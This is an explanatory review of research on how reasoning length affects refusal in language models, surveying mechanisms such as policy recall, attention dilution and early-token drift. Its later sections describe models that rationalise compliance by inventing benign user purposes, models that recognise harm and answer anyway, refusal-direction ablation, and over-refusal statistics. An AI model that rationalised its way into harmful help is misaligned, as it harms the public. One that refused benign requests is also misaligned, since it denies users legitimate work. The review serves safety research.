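# Why longer reasoning makes language models safer or less safe

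## Reasoning models, refusal, and what "longer" means

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of reasoning before its final answer. OpenAI's o1 made the design popular in 2024, and by late 2026 it is the norm. Anthropic, for example, no longer lets users turn off reasoning in its Claude Fable 5.2 model. Developers also train these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with identity theft. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether more reasoning makes refusal more or less likely. Some of the conflict may arise because researchers use "longer" to mean several different things.

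A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. A chat model without reasoning replies directly to the user's prompt. A reasoning model first writes a thinking trace, then a marker that closes the trace, then an answer that depends on both the prompt and the trace. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025), a chat model has to commit to refusing or complying in the first words of its reply ("Sorry" or "Sure"), but a reasoning model can commit before it starts the trace, at any point in the trace, or when it moves from the trace to the answer.

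OpenAI says its models' reasoning traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, but its API does not show them. Researchers who want to read or edit a trace therefore tend to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. A common choice is gpt-oss, which comes in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a format that puts the trace and the answer in separate channels.

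Models learn to reason in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems in mathematics, science or programming, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. In distillation, developers fine-tune a smaller model on reasoning traces that a larger one wrote. DeepSeek made its small R1 models this way, from about 800,000 samples.

Models need separate training to refuse requests. Developers of chat models typically collect judgements of which replies are better and train the model towards those. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used deliberative alignment. As Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it, the model first learns from examples to recall the safety policy (the written rules on what it should and should not help with) and to reason about it in the trace. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which a second model judges safety and supplies the reward. DeepSeek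 also gave the full-sized R1 safety training, using 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but it documented none for the small distilled versions. So an extra thousand tokens of reasoning may mean something different in gpt-oss, where training shaped the trace around a policy, than in a distilled model that only copied its teacher's style.

### Two error rates

The harmful compliance rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that a model answers. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Either rate alone is easy to game, since a model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero but is useless.

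A model's over-refusal rate can't be inferred from its harmful-compliance rate. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured both in 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between them (r = −0.032). On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless ones and produced unsafe content for 0.30% of the harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but produced unsafe content for 29.71% of the harmful ones. Both rates were low for Qwen-2.5-7B (0.80% and 0.16%) and high for Airavata-7B (40.70% and 11.70%). The two language models that judged the replies agreed closely on over-refusal but much less on harmful compliance, which is a reason for caution when studies with different judges report different compliance rates.

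When developers change a single model so that it refuses more harmful requests, it often also refuses more benign ones (over-refusal). *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared safety methods for reasoning models and found that one of them, R2D, achieved high refusal of harmful requests, often by also refusing many more benign ones. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that without a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), 94.67% of replies to harmful requests were harmless and over-refusal was 0%. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, the figures were 99.53% and 0.34%.

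The same check applies to thinking time. Suppose longer traces cut harmful compliance by ten percentage points and raise over-refusal by ten. The model then refuses more often, but there is no sign that it has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

### What researchers vary when they vary "length"

The simplest meaning of "longer" is the length of a trace when nobody interferes with it. This length depends heavily on the request, so sorting traces by length also sorts the requests. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a page of developer documentation, a simple factual question might get no trace, while a multistep mathematics problem triggers deeper reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b wrote over 20,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition. *BiasTrace* (2026) found that the larger gpt-oss-120b averaged 86 tokens at medium effort on questions that probe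 social bias.

Reasoning effort is a setting, such as low, medium or high, that influences how much a model thinks. In gpt-oss, it is a few words in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", that OpenAI trained the model to respond to. At higher levels, the model's reasoning is longer on average and its answers are more accurate. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the problems at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. Anthropic, in its documentation page *Effort*, calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It affects every output token, including those in tool calls, so an agent at low effort also takes fewer actions. Anthropic warns that a given level produces a different amount of thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.5 than on Sonnet 5. The available levels also differ between models. Among those in *Chain-of-Thought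 Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026), some offer low, medium and high, others only high and max, and one a continuous scale. Because the level enters the prompt as text, a change in refusal between low and high effort might come from the extra tokens or from something else the model learned to associate with those words during training.

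Experimenters can control the length of a trace directly by enforcing a thinking budget, which is a limit or target for the number of tokens in the trace. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a simple way to do this, called budget forcing, in *s1*. To shorten a trace, the experimenter inserts the end-of-thinking marker early, and the model goes on to its answer. To lengthen it, the experimenter blocks that marker whenever the model produces it and appends the word "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. Stating a token limit in the prompt worked poorly by comparison, with the model staying within the limit in only two of five test runs. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) later used two versions of the lengthening procedure, one that added "Wait" a chosen number of times and one that kept adding it until the trace reached an exact token count.

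Forcing a model to keep reasoning produces text it would not have written by itself, and the results can depend on what the experimenter inserts. Blocking the marker twice without inserting anything lowered accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 93.0% to 90.2%, while inserting "Wait" kept it at 93.0%. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a specially trained token and got larger gains, though only in cases where "Wait" already helped. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw that blocking the marker too often can send a model into repetitive loops. If a model starts complying with harmful requests after many forced continuations, the cause may be the added length, the loops, or an inserted word that prompts the model to reconsider a refusal.

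The last meaning of "longer" is having thinking switched on rather than off. This changes the structure of the output as much as its length, since with thinking off the model has no text in which to work anything out before it replies. Switching thinking off can also be difficult. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) set the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20b to "none" and still got a trace in all 1,000 cases. Low effort, however, can have the same effect as switching thinking off. In *BiasTrace*, the median trace of gpt-oss-120b at low effort had zero tokens. The comparison is often impossible on the newest commercial models, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 reject requests for no reasoning.

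Results from one of these manipulations need not carry over to another, as Muennighoff and colleagues show with a single model on a single test. When they forced the model to continue, its accuracy on 30 competition problems rose from 50% to 57%. That is only two more problems, but accuracy also rose across the range of shorter budgets. When they instead let the model write freely and kept only samples under a length limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit. Their explanation is that short traces tend to be those in which the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Making a model reason for longer can therefore improve its accuracy even when its naturally long traces are less accurate than its short ones.

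### An invented example of confounding

Safety data have the same trap in them. The numbers below are made up.

| Invented data | Requests | Tokens per trace | Requests answered | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 100 | 200 | 2 | 2% |
| Disguised harmful requests | 100 | 2,000 | 40 | 40% |

Across all 200 requests, trace length correlates with compliance at about 0.47, but we assume that length has no effect within either group. This invented model would still answer 2% of the plain requests if its traces were stretched to 2,000 tokens, and 40% of the disguised requests if its traces were cut to 200. The correlation arises because the disguise is a confounder, a common cause of both longer traces and more compliance. It lengthens the trace because there is more to untangle, and separately makes the request harder to recognise as harmful. An analyst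 who saw only the lengths and outcomes might wrongly conclude that ten times the thinking makes a model twenty times as likely to help with harm.

The true effect could even run the other way. If traces on disguised requests varied around 2,000 tokens, with 44% compliance in the shorter half and 36% in the longer half, longer thinking would go with safer behaviour on the requests that matter, but the pooled correlation between length and compliance would still be positive.

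This pattern appears in real data outside safety. *Medmarks* (2026), a set of medical tests, found that raising the reasoning effort of the gpt-oss models to high improved their results, and that they spent more tokens on the questions they got wrong. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) correlated measurements inside the network with problem difficulty, and some of the correlations changed sign after a correction for trace length.

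A partial remedy is to compare many traces for the same request. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) did this and found that shorter traces were generally more accurate. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared each trace's length with that of the typical correct trace for the same question, and found that length mattered mainly on questions the model solves some of the time. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest ones. Refusal presumably works similarly. If a model always refuses a request, length makes no difference to the outcome, so a benchmark full of such requests will show little effect even if length matters for other requests. Comparing traces for the same request still does not establish cause, since a trace may be long because it went wrong early.

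### Tools for testing causes

Several of the experiments in later sections look inside the network or manipulate the trace sentence by sentence, and they share a small vocabulary.

A hidden state is the vector of numbers a network uses to represent the text at one token. In gpt-oss, this vector has 2,880 entries, and each layer updates it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one property from hidden states, such as whether the model is about to refuse. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain this information, but not whether the network uses it.

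A refusal direction is a direction in the space of hidden states along which refusal becomes more or less likely. The usual recipe is to average the hidden states on harmful requests, average them on harmless ones, and subtract, which gives a vector $r$. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states during generation to see what changes, so that a state $x$ becomes $x + r$. Ablation means switching off a component or direction to see what it was doing. For a direction, with $\hat{r}$ standing for $r$ scaled to length one, this amounts to

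$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x),$$

which removes the part of $x$ that lies along $r$ and leaves the rest alone.

The recipe comes from an influential paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, ablating one direction largely stopped it from refusing harmful requests, and adding that direction made it refuse harmless ones, including a question about the health benefits of yoga. Those models wrote no thinking trace. The same ablation worked less reliably in the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested.

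In resampling, the experimenter cuts the text of a reasoning trace at some point and has the model continue from there many times. If nine in ten continuations end in refusal when the cut comes just before a sentence, but only two in ten do when it comes just after, that sentence probably made refusal less likely. *Thought Branches* (2025) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, because a single trace is one of many the model could have written.

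Interventional evidence is evidence from changing the supposed cause while holding the rest fixed. The methods in the following sections differ in how close they come to that, and run roughly in this order from the weakest test of cause to the strongest:

1. Reading traces. A researcher can count how often an excuse for the user appears before a harmful answer, but the excuse may be a by-product of an outcome that was already coming.
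2. Varying length, by effort, budget or switch. This does change something. The added tokens have content, however, and the comparison cannot separate the amount of text from what the text contains.
3. Changing training. Researchers train otherwise similar models with and without one ingredient, for instance examples that reason about a safety policy, and see whether extra thinking still helps. Training tends to shift other habits at the same time.
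4. Resampling or rewriting text. The model and the request stay the same while one sentence changes, so the content of the reasoning is on trial and its length hardly varies. An edited sentence may still be one that the model would rarely write.
5. Intervening on internals. Here the request and even the trace can stay fixed while the experimenter alters a direction or an attention pattern inside the network, which is the most direct test of a proposed mechanism, provided that the change does not simply damage the model.

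## The proposed explanations and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed at least eight explanations for why longer thinking changes how often a model refuses. Three imply that it should make models safer, three imply that it should make them less safe, and two could produce either result. Several could apply to the same reasoning trace, so an experiment will rarely rule out all but one. But researchers can change one proposed cause and see whether the refusal rate changes too.

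### Why longer thinking might help

Some harmful requests don't look harmful. The user may disguise the aim, or leave the model to infer it from a long document. The model then has to work out what the user wants and judge whether to help. A model that answers at once may respond only to the literal wording of the request. With a thinking trace, it can first write down the likely aim, such as "this is a plan for identity theft". That statement can then trigger the refusal habits the model learned on openly harmful requests.

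If this is how thinking helps, the benefit should be large for disguised requests and close to zero for plain ones. Stating the aim openly in the prompt should make the extra thinking unnecessary. Over-refusal should also fall, because the model can use the same thinking to recognize that "How do I kill a Python process?" is about software. If a model gained as much on plain requests, or refused more of everything, that would be evidence for a different explanation.

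The hard part may be judging the aim rather than working it out, though. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gave 15 models the same harmful aims, either stated outright or left for the model to infer. When the prompt contained no other text, the models fulfilled practically none of the stated aims but, on average, 40% to 48% of the inferred ones. They then tested gpt-oss-20b on harmless aims that required the same kind of inference. In contexts of 64,000 tokens, it worked out 95% to 100% of these but avoided fulfilling only 40% to 53% of the harmful ones. So the model can probably infer the aim in most cases but then fails to judge it. Extra thinking might still help by giving the model a chance to judge whether to assist with the aim it has inferred.

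Another proposal is that thinking gives the model room to recall the safety policy. This applies most clearly to models trained by deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which only the stronger model that writes the example traces sees the policies, so the model in training has to recall the rules from memory. Identifying the kind of request and stating the rule takes some tokens, and the model has to do both before it can compare the request with the rule. A very short trace may end before the model states the rule. Once the rule is in the trace, the model can use it when generating every later token.

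This explanation makes three predictions that are fairly easy to test. Models that never learned a policy, such as those distilled only on mathematics, should gain little safety from longer traces. Pasting the policy into the prompt should help as much as the extra thinking does. Finally, safety should improve abruptly when the model writes down the right rule, and another thousand tokens after that should add almost nothing.

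A model can also know a rule and still misapply it to an unfamiliar case. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, lists four conditions for a safe response to an adversary. The model must be able to tell the parts of its input apart, such as the user's instructions and the text of a web page. There must be a specification of what is allowed. The model must know that specification, and it must be able to apply it to particular cases, including ones unlike anything in training. The paper argues that extra thinking helps with the fourth condition, but it makes no claim about the other three. It compares the model to a judge and the specification to the law, since more time can help a judge apply the law better but does not close loopholes in it.

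Longer thinking should therefore help most when a clear rule applies to an unusual case. The results for o1-preview and o1-mini roughly fit this prediction. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as ignoring instructions planted in a web page, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as thinking increased. On misuse requests, where the policy leaves room for interpretation, the researchers found little evidence that more thinking helped against a persistent automated attacker.

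In many of the clear-rule tasks, the prompt contained the rule, so better recall can't explain the gain on those tasks. The comparison with misuse requests is harder to interpret because the policy for those requests is vaguer and the model also has to remember it. A cleaner test would put a precise and a vague version of the same policy in the prompt and vary how long the model reasons with each.

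### Why longer thinking might hurt

The idea of drift from the early tokens comes from research on chat models that wrote no reasoning trace. In 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply and leaves later ones much as they were. Their measurements on Llama and Gemma models supported this. It happens because people who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, and hardly anyone writes a reply that begins to help and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with "I cannot" almost never produces a half-harmful reply, so it receives no penalty that could teach it to turn back.

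If a reasoning model's trace opens with something like "Okay, the user wants a plan", the model has already passed the token positions where training made refusal likely. Each sentence of ordinary problem-solving after that makes an ordinary answer more likely.

If this explanation is right, the subject of the intervening text should hardly matter, and a long stretch of irrelevant but fluent text should also raise compliance. Safety training that reaches later positions should weaken the effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes one such method, in which ordering the training examples in stages made the model suppress unsafe tokens about 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100.

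A model that drifts may still carry information about the harm late in its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of responses and read the hidden states there. The deeper the insertion, the easier it was to tell harmful responses from harmless ones. The network apparently makes little use of this information as it continues the text.

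#### Attention dilution

Attention dilution also blames the amount of text, but through a specific piece of arithmetic. Each layer of the network contains attention heads, units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every earlier token a score $s_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

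Every thinking token adds a term to the denominator. Suppose that the request has 50 tokens, that each scores 2 above the thinking tokens, and that there are $n$ thinking tokens. The request then receives

$$\frac{50e^{2}}{50e^{2}+n}$$

of the head's attention. That is 42% after 500 thinking tokens and 7% after 5,000. If the current token gets less information about the harmful request, it also has less reason to begin a refusal.

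However, a larger gap in scores can prevent this dilution. Raising the gap from 2 to $2+\ln 10$, or about 4.3, multiplies the request's term by ten, which exactly offsets ten times as many thinking tokens and restores the 42%. Dilution therefore depends on whether the gap grows enough as the reasoning gets longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general result that the gap needed to keep attention concentrated grows only with the logarithm of the length.

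Scores cannot keep up indefinitely. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that if scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on every token must eventually shrink in proportion to $1/n$, though this can take a very long context. When they ran Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code, the distance between a head's highest and lowest score averaged 5.69. If a head with that spread gave all 50 request tokens its highest score and all thinking tokens its lowest, then by the formula above the request would receive 75% of the attention after 5,000 thinking tokens and 23% after 50,000. Most heads will give the request less attention than this ideal one, but the conclusion is sensitive to the assumed gap of 2.

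The best evidence that dilution can break a model's behaviour comes from document search. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model to name the relevant document among thousands in its context. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and accuracy on one dataset fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. They then changed the supposed cause, using a method from *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) that multiplies the scores by $s\log N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ a tuned constant. If the relevant document scores $\Delta$ above a typical competitor, its weight becomes roughly

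$$\frac{1}{1+N^{\,1-s\Delta}},$$

which holds up as $N$ grows, provided that $s\Delta$ is greater than 1. Accuracy at 10,000 documents rose to about 17%. Adding a learned constant to the denominator, as gpt-oss does, raised it only to 2.5%. This is interventional evidence for dilution, but about finding documents, and the collections ran to about a million tokens, far longer than most thinking traces.

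Studies of how reasoning affects instruction-following are more relevant to refusal. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 of 14 models became worse at obeying simple constraints, such as a word limit, when asked to reason step by step before answering. The models also paid less attention to the words stating the constraint while they wrote the answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that models obeyed such instructions less as their traces grew longer, and that limiting trace length restored some obedience but made the mathematics worse. Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the growing distance between the instruction and the answer. Dilution would produce these results, but so would a model focusing on the content of the task and neglecting simple constraints, a pattern Li and colleagues saw in the outputs. Models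 also learn safety rules in training, unlike a word limit given in the prompt, so there may be no words in the prompt stating the rule for the model to attend to.

Dilution and drift both predict that irrelevant filler should raise compliance with harmful requests. An experimenter could distinguish them by repeating the request near the end of the trace or by raising the attention scores of its tokens. Either change should restore refusal if dilution is the cause, but there is no obvious reason why it should if the cause is shallow training. However, a thinking trace often restates the request by itself, so attention to the original words can fall without much loss of information.

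Dilution should also weaken the internal signs of refusal gradually, but in at least some models they don't fade that way. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it along the traces of several poorly aligned models. The predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed level for most of the trace, then dropped abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, which they then disabled. Neither dilution nor gradual drift easily explains this pattern, although a probe trained on the ends of finished exchanges may not measure quite the same thing in the middle of a trace.

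#### A search for interpretations that permit compliance

The remaining explanation for why longer reasoning can make models less safe concerns the content of the reasoning trace. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied how models trained on mathematics or code responded to undisguised harmful requests. A model would often note that the request was harmful, suggest that the user might be a security professional or a novelist, and then answer as if the user had said so. This is rationalisation toward compliance, in which the model's reasoning supplies an excuse for helping that the user never gave. In other traces, the model speculated about a legal exception or some good that might come of the answer.

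A longer trace gives such an excuse more chances to appear. If each sentence had a 2% chance of introducing one (an invented figure), 18% of traces would contain an excuse after 10 sentences and 87% after 100. Training on problems that always have a solution may also make excuses more likely by teaching the model to keep looking for a way to answer. Models do not seem to copy the excuses from their training data, since Yong and Bach did not find the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the data used to train one of the affected models.

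This explanation predicts that the wording of the reasoning should matter a great deal and its length very little. Adding filler that contains no excuses should not make the model less safe, and replacing an excuse with a neutral sentence should bring the refusal back. The model should also still recognise the harm in the request, as it did in more than 85% of the cases Yong and Bach identified. An earlier study found that forcing models not to think made them safer, which Yong and Bach attribute to the model having nowhere to write an excuse. Drift and dilution would explain that finding equally well, because switching thinking off also removes the long reasoning.

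The explanation is also incomplete. By its proponents' own count, excuses appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the cases where a model gave a harmful answer. A charitable reading is sometimes correct, so searching for one should also reduce over-refusal on borderline requests from users with ordinary purposes. The explanation therefore predicts that the rates of harmful answers and over-refusal move in opposite directions.

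### Explanations that fit either result

Whether a model refuses or complies may be determined while it processes the prompt, before it starts reasoning. The trace would then fill in text that leads to that outcome. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the trace in four open-weight models. Given one request the model later refused and one it later answered, the probe correctly ranked which was more likely to be refused 84% to 95% of the time. A probe given only the text of that first token did little better than guessing.

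Even if a model decides whether to refuse before it starts reasoning, refusal rates could still vary with reasoning length, because effort settings are part of the prompt and could affect the decision directly. The extra tokens would then contribute nothing to it. An experimenter could test this by keeping the prompt identical and changing the length only after the trace has begun. If the decision came first, the refusal rate should stay the same.

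A successful probe does not prove that the decision came before the reasoning. The hidden state might only reflect how blatant the request is, and blatant requests end in refusal whether the prompt or the trace determines the outcome. A better test is to hold the request fixed and see whether different traces lead to different outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the outcome varied much less once they fixed a particular trace, so the trace partly determines the outcome. In distilled models, though, small differences in the opening sentence could determine it completely. That suggests a middle position, in which the decision comes after thinking starts but so early that most of the trace makes no difference.

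*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) proposed the idea of a stable default to explain why models recommend honesty more often after reasoning. Each answer corresponds to a region in the space of hidden states, and some regions are larger than others. Every token the model writes moves the hidden state a little, so a few tokens can move it from a small region into a neighbouring one, while a large region is hard to leave. Reasoning therefore tends to move the model to the answer with the larger region, even if the text contains no good argument for that answer.

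Under the geometric account, either refusal or compliance could be the stable answer. Extensive safety training might make refusal stable, while training only on solvable problems might make compliance stable. If refusal is the stable answer, then rewording the request, resampling the trace or adding random noise to the hidden states should turn many compliant answers into refusals but few refusals into compliance. Yuan and colleagues found this asymmetry between deceptive and honest answers. The geometric account would be in doubt if only sentences with a relevant argument changed the outcome and random disturbances flipped both answers equally often.

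### A toy chain

A small invented model shows how the same process can make length help or hurt. Suppose the model starts out undecided. With each sentence of the trace it settles on refusal with probability $r$ or on compliance with probability $c$, and once settled it stays there. If it is still undecided at the end, it refuses half the time. After $L$ sentences, the chance of refusal is

$$P(L) = \frac{r}{r+c}\left(1-q^{L}\right)+\frac{1}{2}\,q^{L}, \qquad q = 1-r-c,$$

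where $q^L$ is the chance that it is still undecided.

| Illustration only | No thinking | 10 sentences | 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r=0.04$, $c=0.01$ | 50% | 62% | 80% |
| $r=0.01$, $c=0.04$ | 50% | 38% | 20% |

Longer reasoning amplifies whichever tendency is stronger. Recalling a policy would raise $r$, and a habit of inventing excuses would raise $c$. If the model decides at the start, length has no effect. If it decided nine requests in ten this way, the 18-point difference between 10 and 100 sentences in the first row would shrink to less than two points.

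Averages can also hide the effect completely. If half of a benchmark's requests behave like the first row and half like the second, its refusal rate is 50% at every length, even though length changes the odds of refusal for every request.

The stable-default idea requires a different chain, because it allows the model to leave an answer it has reached. If the model switches from compliance to refusal with probability 0.04 per sentence, and back with probability 0.01, a model that starts out complying refuses 32% of the time after 10 sentences and 80% after 100. One that starts out refusing still refuses 92% of the time after 10 sentences and 80% after 100. So even with refusal as the stronger default, longer thinking would make the model less safe on requests it would have refused immediately.

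### Distinguishing predictions

| Explanation | Expected effect of longer thinking | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring intent | Safer, mainly on disguised requests | Stating the aim in the prompt removes the benefit | Plain requests benefit just as much |
| Recalling the safety policy | Safer, in models trained on a policy | Putting the policy in the prompt replaces the extra thinking | Models with no policy training gain equally |
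| Applying a known rule to an unfamiliar case | Safer where the rule is clear | The benefit remains with the rule in the prompt and disappears when the rule is vague | Thinking helps equally with vague rules |
| Drift from early tokens | Less safe | Filler raises compliance, and safety training at later positions prevents it | Deeper safety training makes no difference |
| Attention dilution | Less safe, gradually | Raising attention to the request restores refusal at the same length | Refusal drops although attention to the request has held up |
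| Search for permissive interpretations | Less safe on harmful requests, less over-refusal on harmless ones | Replacing the excuse restores refusal, and neutral filler does no harm | Compliance stays the same without the excuse |
| Decision before thinking | None from the added tokens; the setting that controls thinking may shift refusal either way | With the prompt fixed, different traces and lengths give the same outcome | Different traces for one prompt lead to different outcomes |
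| Most stable default | Towards the default, whichever it is | Random disturbances flip one answer far more often than the other | Both answers flip equally often, and only relevant arguments have an effect |

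## What the written reasoning shows about inferring intent

If longer thinking makes models safer by giving them time to infer intent, the inference should appear in the reasoning trace. As a harmless example, suppose Ana asks an AI office assistant what is happening on Friday afternoon. The assistant can read her colleagues' messages and has a rule against spoiling surprises. One message is a booking for a meeting room at four o'clock, another is a cake order, and a third is an invitation to everyone on the team except Ana. In its trace, the assistant would restate the request, infer from the messages that Ana's colleagues are planning a surprise party for her, and check this against its rule before declining to tell her.

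The assistant could spoil the surprise in several ways. It might not connect the messages, and tell Ana about a room booking and a cake. It might work out that there is a party and tell her, without thinking of the rule. Or it might remember the rule but decide that Ana must already know. Only in the first case does the assistant fail to infer what is going on.

### Harmful aims spread over long documents

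The most detailed evidence comes from the study in which models had to infer harmful aims from long documents. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) released it in February as *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?* and later expanded and retitled it. The February paper gives the number of models as 14, but its results cover 15, as in the later version.

Each model received 100 harmful requests in four forms. In one, the document stated the request outright. In the others, the model had to infer it by combining facts, by following a chain of facts, or by deducing a link that no fact stated. The request or facts appeared either alone or within 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of unrelated books. Averaged over all models, 95% of replies to stated requests were still safe at 64,000 tokens. For inferred requests, the share fell from 56% with no surrounding text to 42%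 at 64,000 tokens. Models that reason better were not reliably safer. Of the 15 models, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest mathematics score on a public leaderboard, but even with no surrounding text it replied safely to only 28% to 48% of the inferred requests, depending on the type of inference, compared with 76% to 92% for GPT-5.2.

The researchers then varied reasoning effort. The figures come from two models and several settings, all with inferred requests:

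| Model and setting | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, average tokens of reasoning | 50 | 220 | 599 |
| gpt-oss-120b, safe replies, average over seven document lengths | 27.0% | 64.6% | 80.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, safe replies, no surrounding text | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, safe replies, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b, safe replies, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |
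| gpt-oss-20b, failure to identify the harm, 16,000 tokens | 72.7% | 21.7% | 13.0% |

Effort helped most where the intent was hardest to infer, which is roughly what the intent explanation predicts. Between low and high effort, gpt-oss-120b's rate of safe replies rose from 31% to 80% on requests that only required combining facts, and from 21% to 81% on those that required deducing a link. When the document stated the request, the model was already safe at least 98% of the time at medium effort, so more thinking could improve little.

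As effort rises, the model identifies the harm more often (last row of the table) and gives more safe replies. This seems to show that recognizing the harm makes replies safer, but Fu, Shahgir and colleagues describe their analysis of the traces as observational. They varied effort rather than recognition, so higher effort could have increased recognition and safe replies independently. Even at high effort, 24% of replies were unsafe, and failure to identify the harm can account for at most 13 of those 24 percentage points. In the other cases, the model identified the harm and still complied.

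The published traces suggest that "failure to identify the harm" may not mean failure to understand the request. In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to infer that a prompt was requesting a computer attack. At low effort, it summarized the attack correctly in a couple of lines and then explained it, without considering whether its policy allowed this. At medium effort, it considered the policy, decided that an educational framing would make the explanation acceptable, and explained most of the attack. At high effort, it weighed the policy at some length and refused. The model worked out the procedure in all three traces, and the extra text in the longer ones is largely about whether to describe it.

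The medium-effort reply in that example also counts as safe in the study's statistics. A judge model scored replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5, meaning the reply completely fulfilled the request, counted as unsafe. This reply got a 4, the score for replies that contain explicitly prohibited content but fall short of what the user wanted. So part of the rise in safe replies may come from harmful answers becoming less complete.

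Like gpt-oss-20b, two other models could infer harmless aims but often fulfilled harmful requests of the same form. Gemini 3 Flash correctly inferred 95% to 100% of the harmless aims, but at 64,000 tokens it replied safely to only 2% of the harmful requests in two of the three forms that required inference.

One experiment supports the intent explanation by making the aim of a harmful request easier to recognise. When the researchers replaced the unrelated books with neutral text on the subject of the request, gpt-oss-120b's rate of safe replies rose by 11 percentage points at 4,000 tokens and by 32 at 64,000. The document was the same length in both conditions, so this is evidence that a clearer aim causes safer replies. It doesn't establish that longer thinking also helps by making the aim clearer.

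### Recognising the harm and answering anyway

Researchers noticed early on that reasoning models sometimes write that a request is harmful and then fulfil it. In February 2025, a few weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) assessed R1 and a 70-billion-parameter distilled version in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. They reported that the trace usually determined whether the answer was safe. If the trace contained a judgement that the model shouldn't answer, the model refused, and otherwise it complied. However, in some of their examples of disguised requests, the trace mentions the danger at the start and R1 still follows the user's instructions. In others, the disguise led R1 to misjudge the request, or the trace doesn't address safety at all. The paper gives examples of these patterns but doesn't count how often each occurred.

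In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave R1 and four other reasoning models 2,000 prompts from a collection of disguised requests. One language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and another judged whether the trace had explicitly identified a risk. The trace had done so in 93.7% of R1's harmful answers. In 57% of those answers, R1 added a warning, as if that dealt with the problem. In another 41%, it decided that the user's purpose was harmless, which is rationalisation toward compliance. In the remaining 2%, it was confused by contradictory conditions in the prompt. The proportions were similar in the other four models. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues later borrowed these categories.

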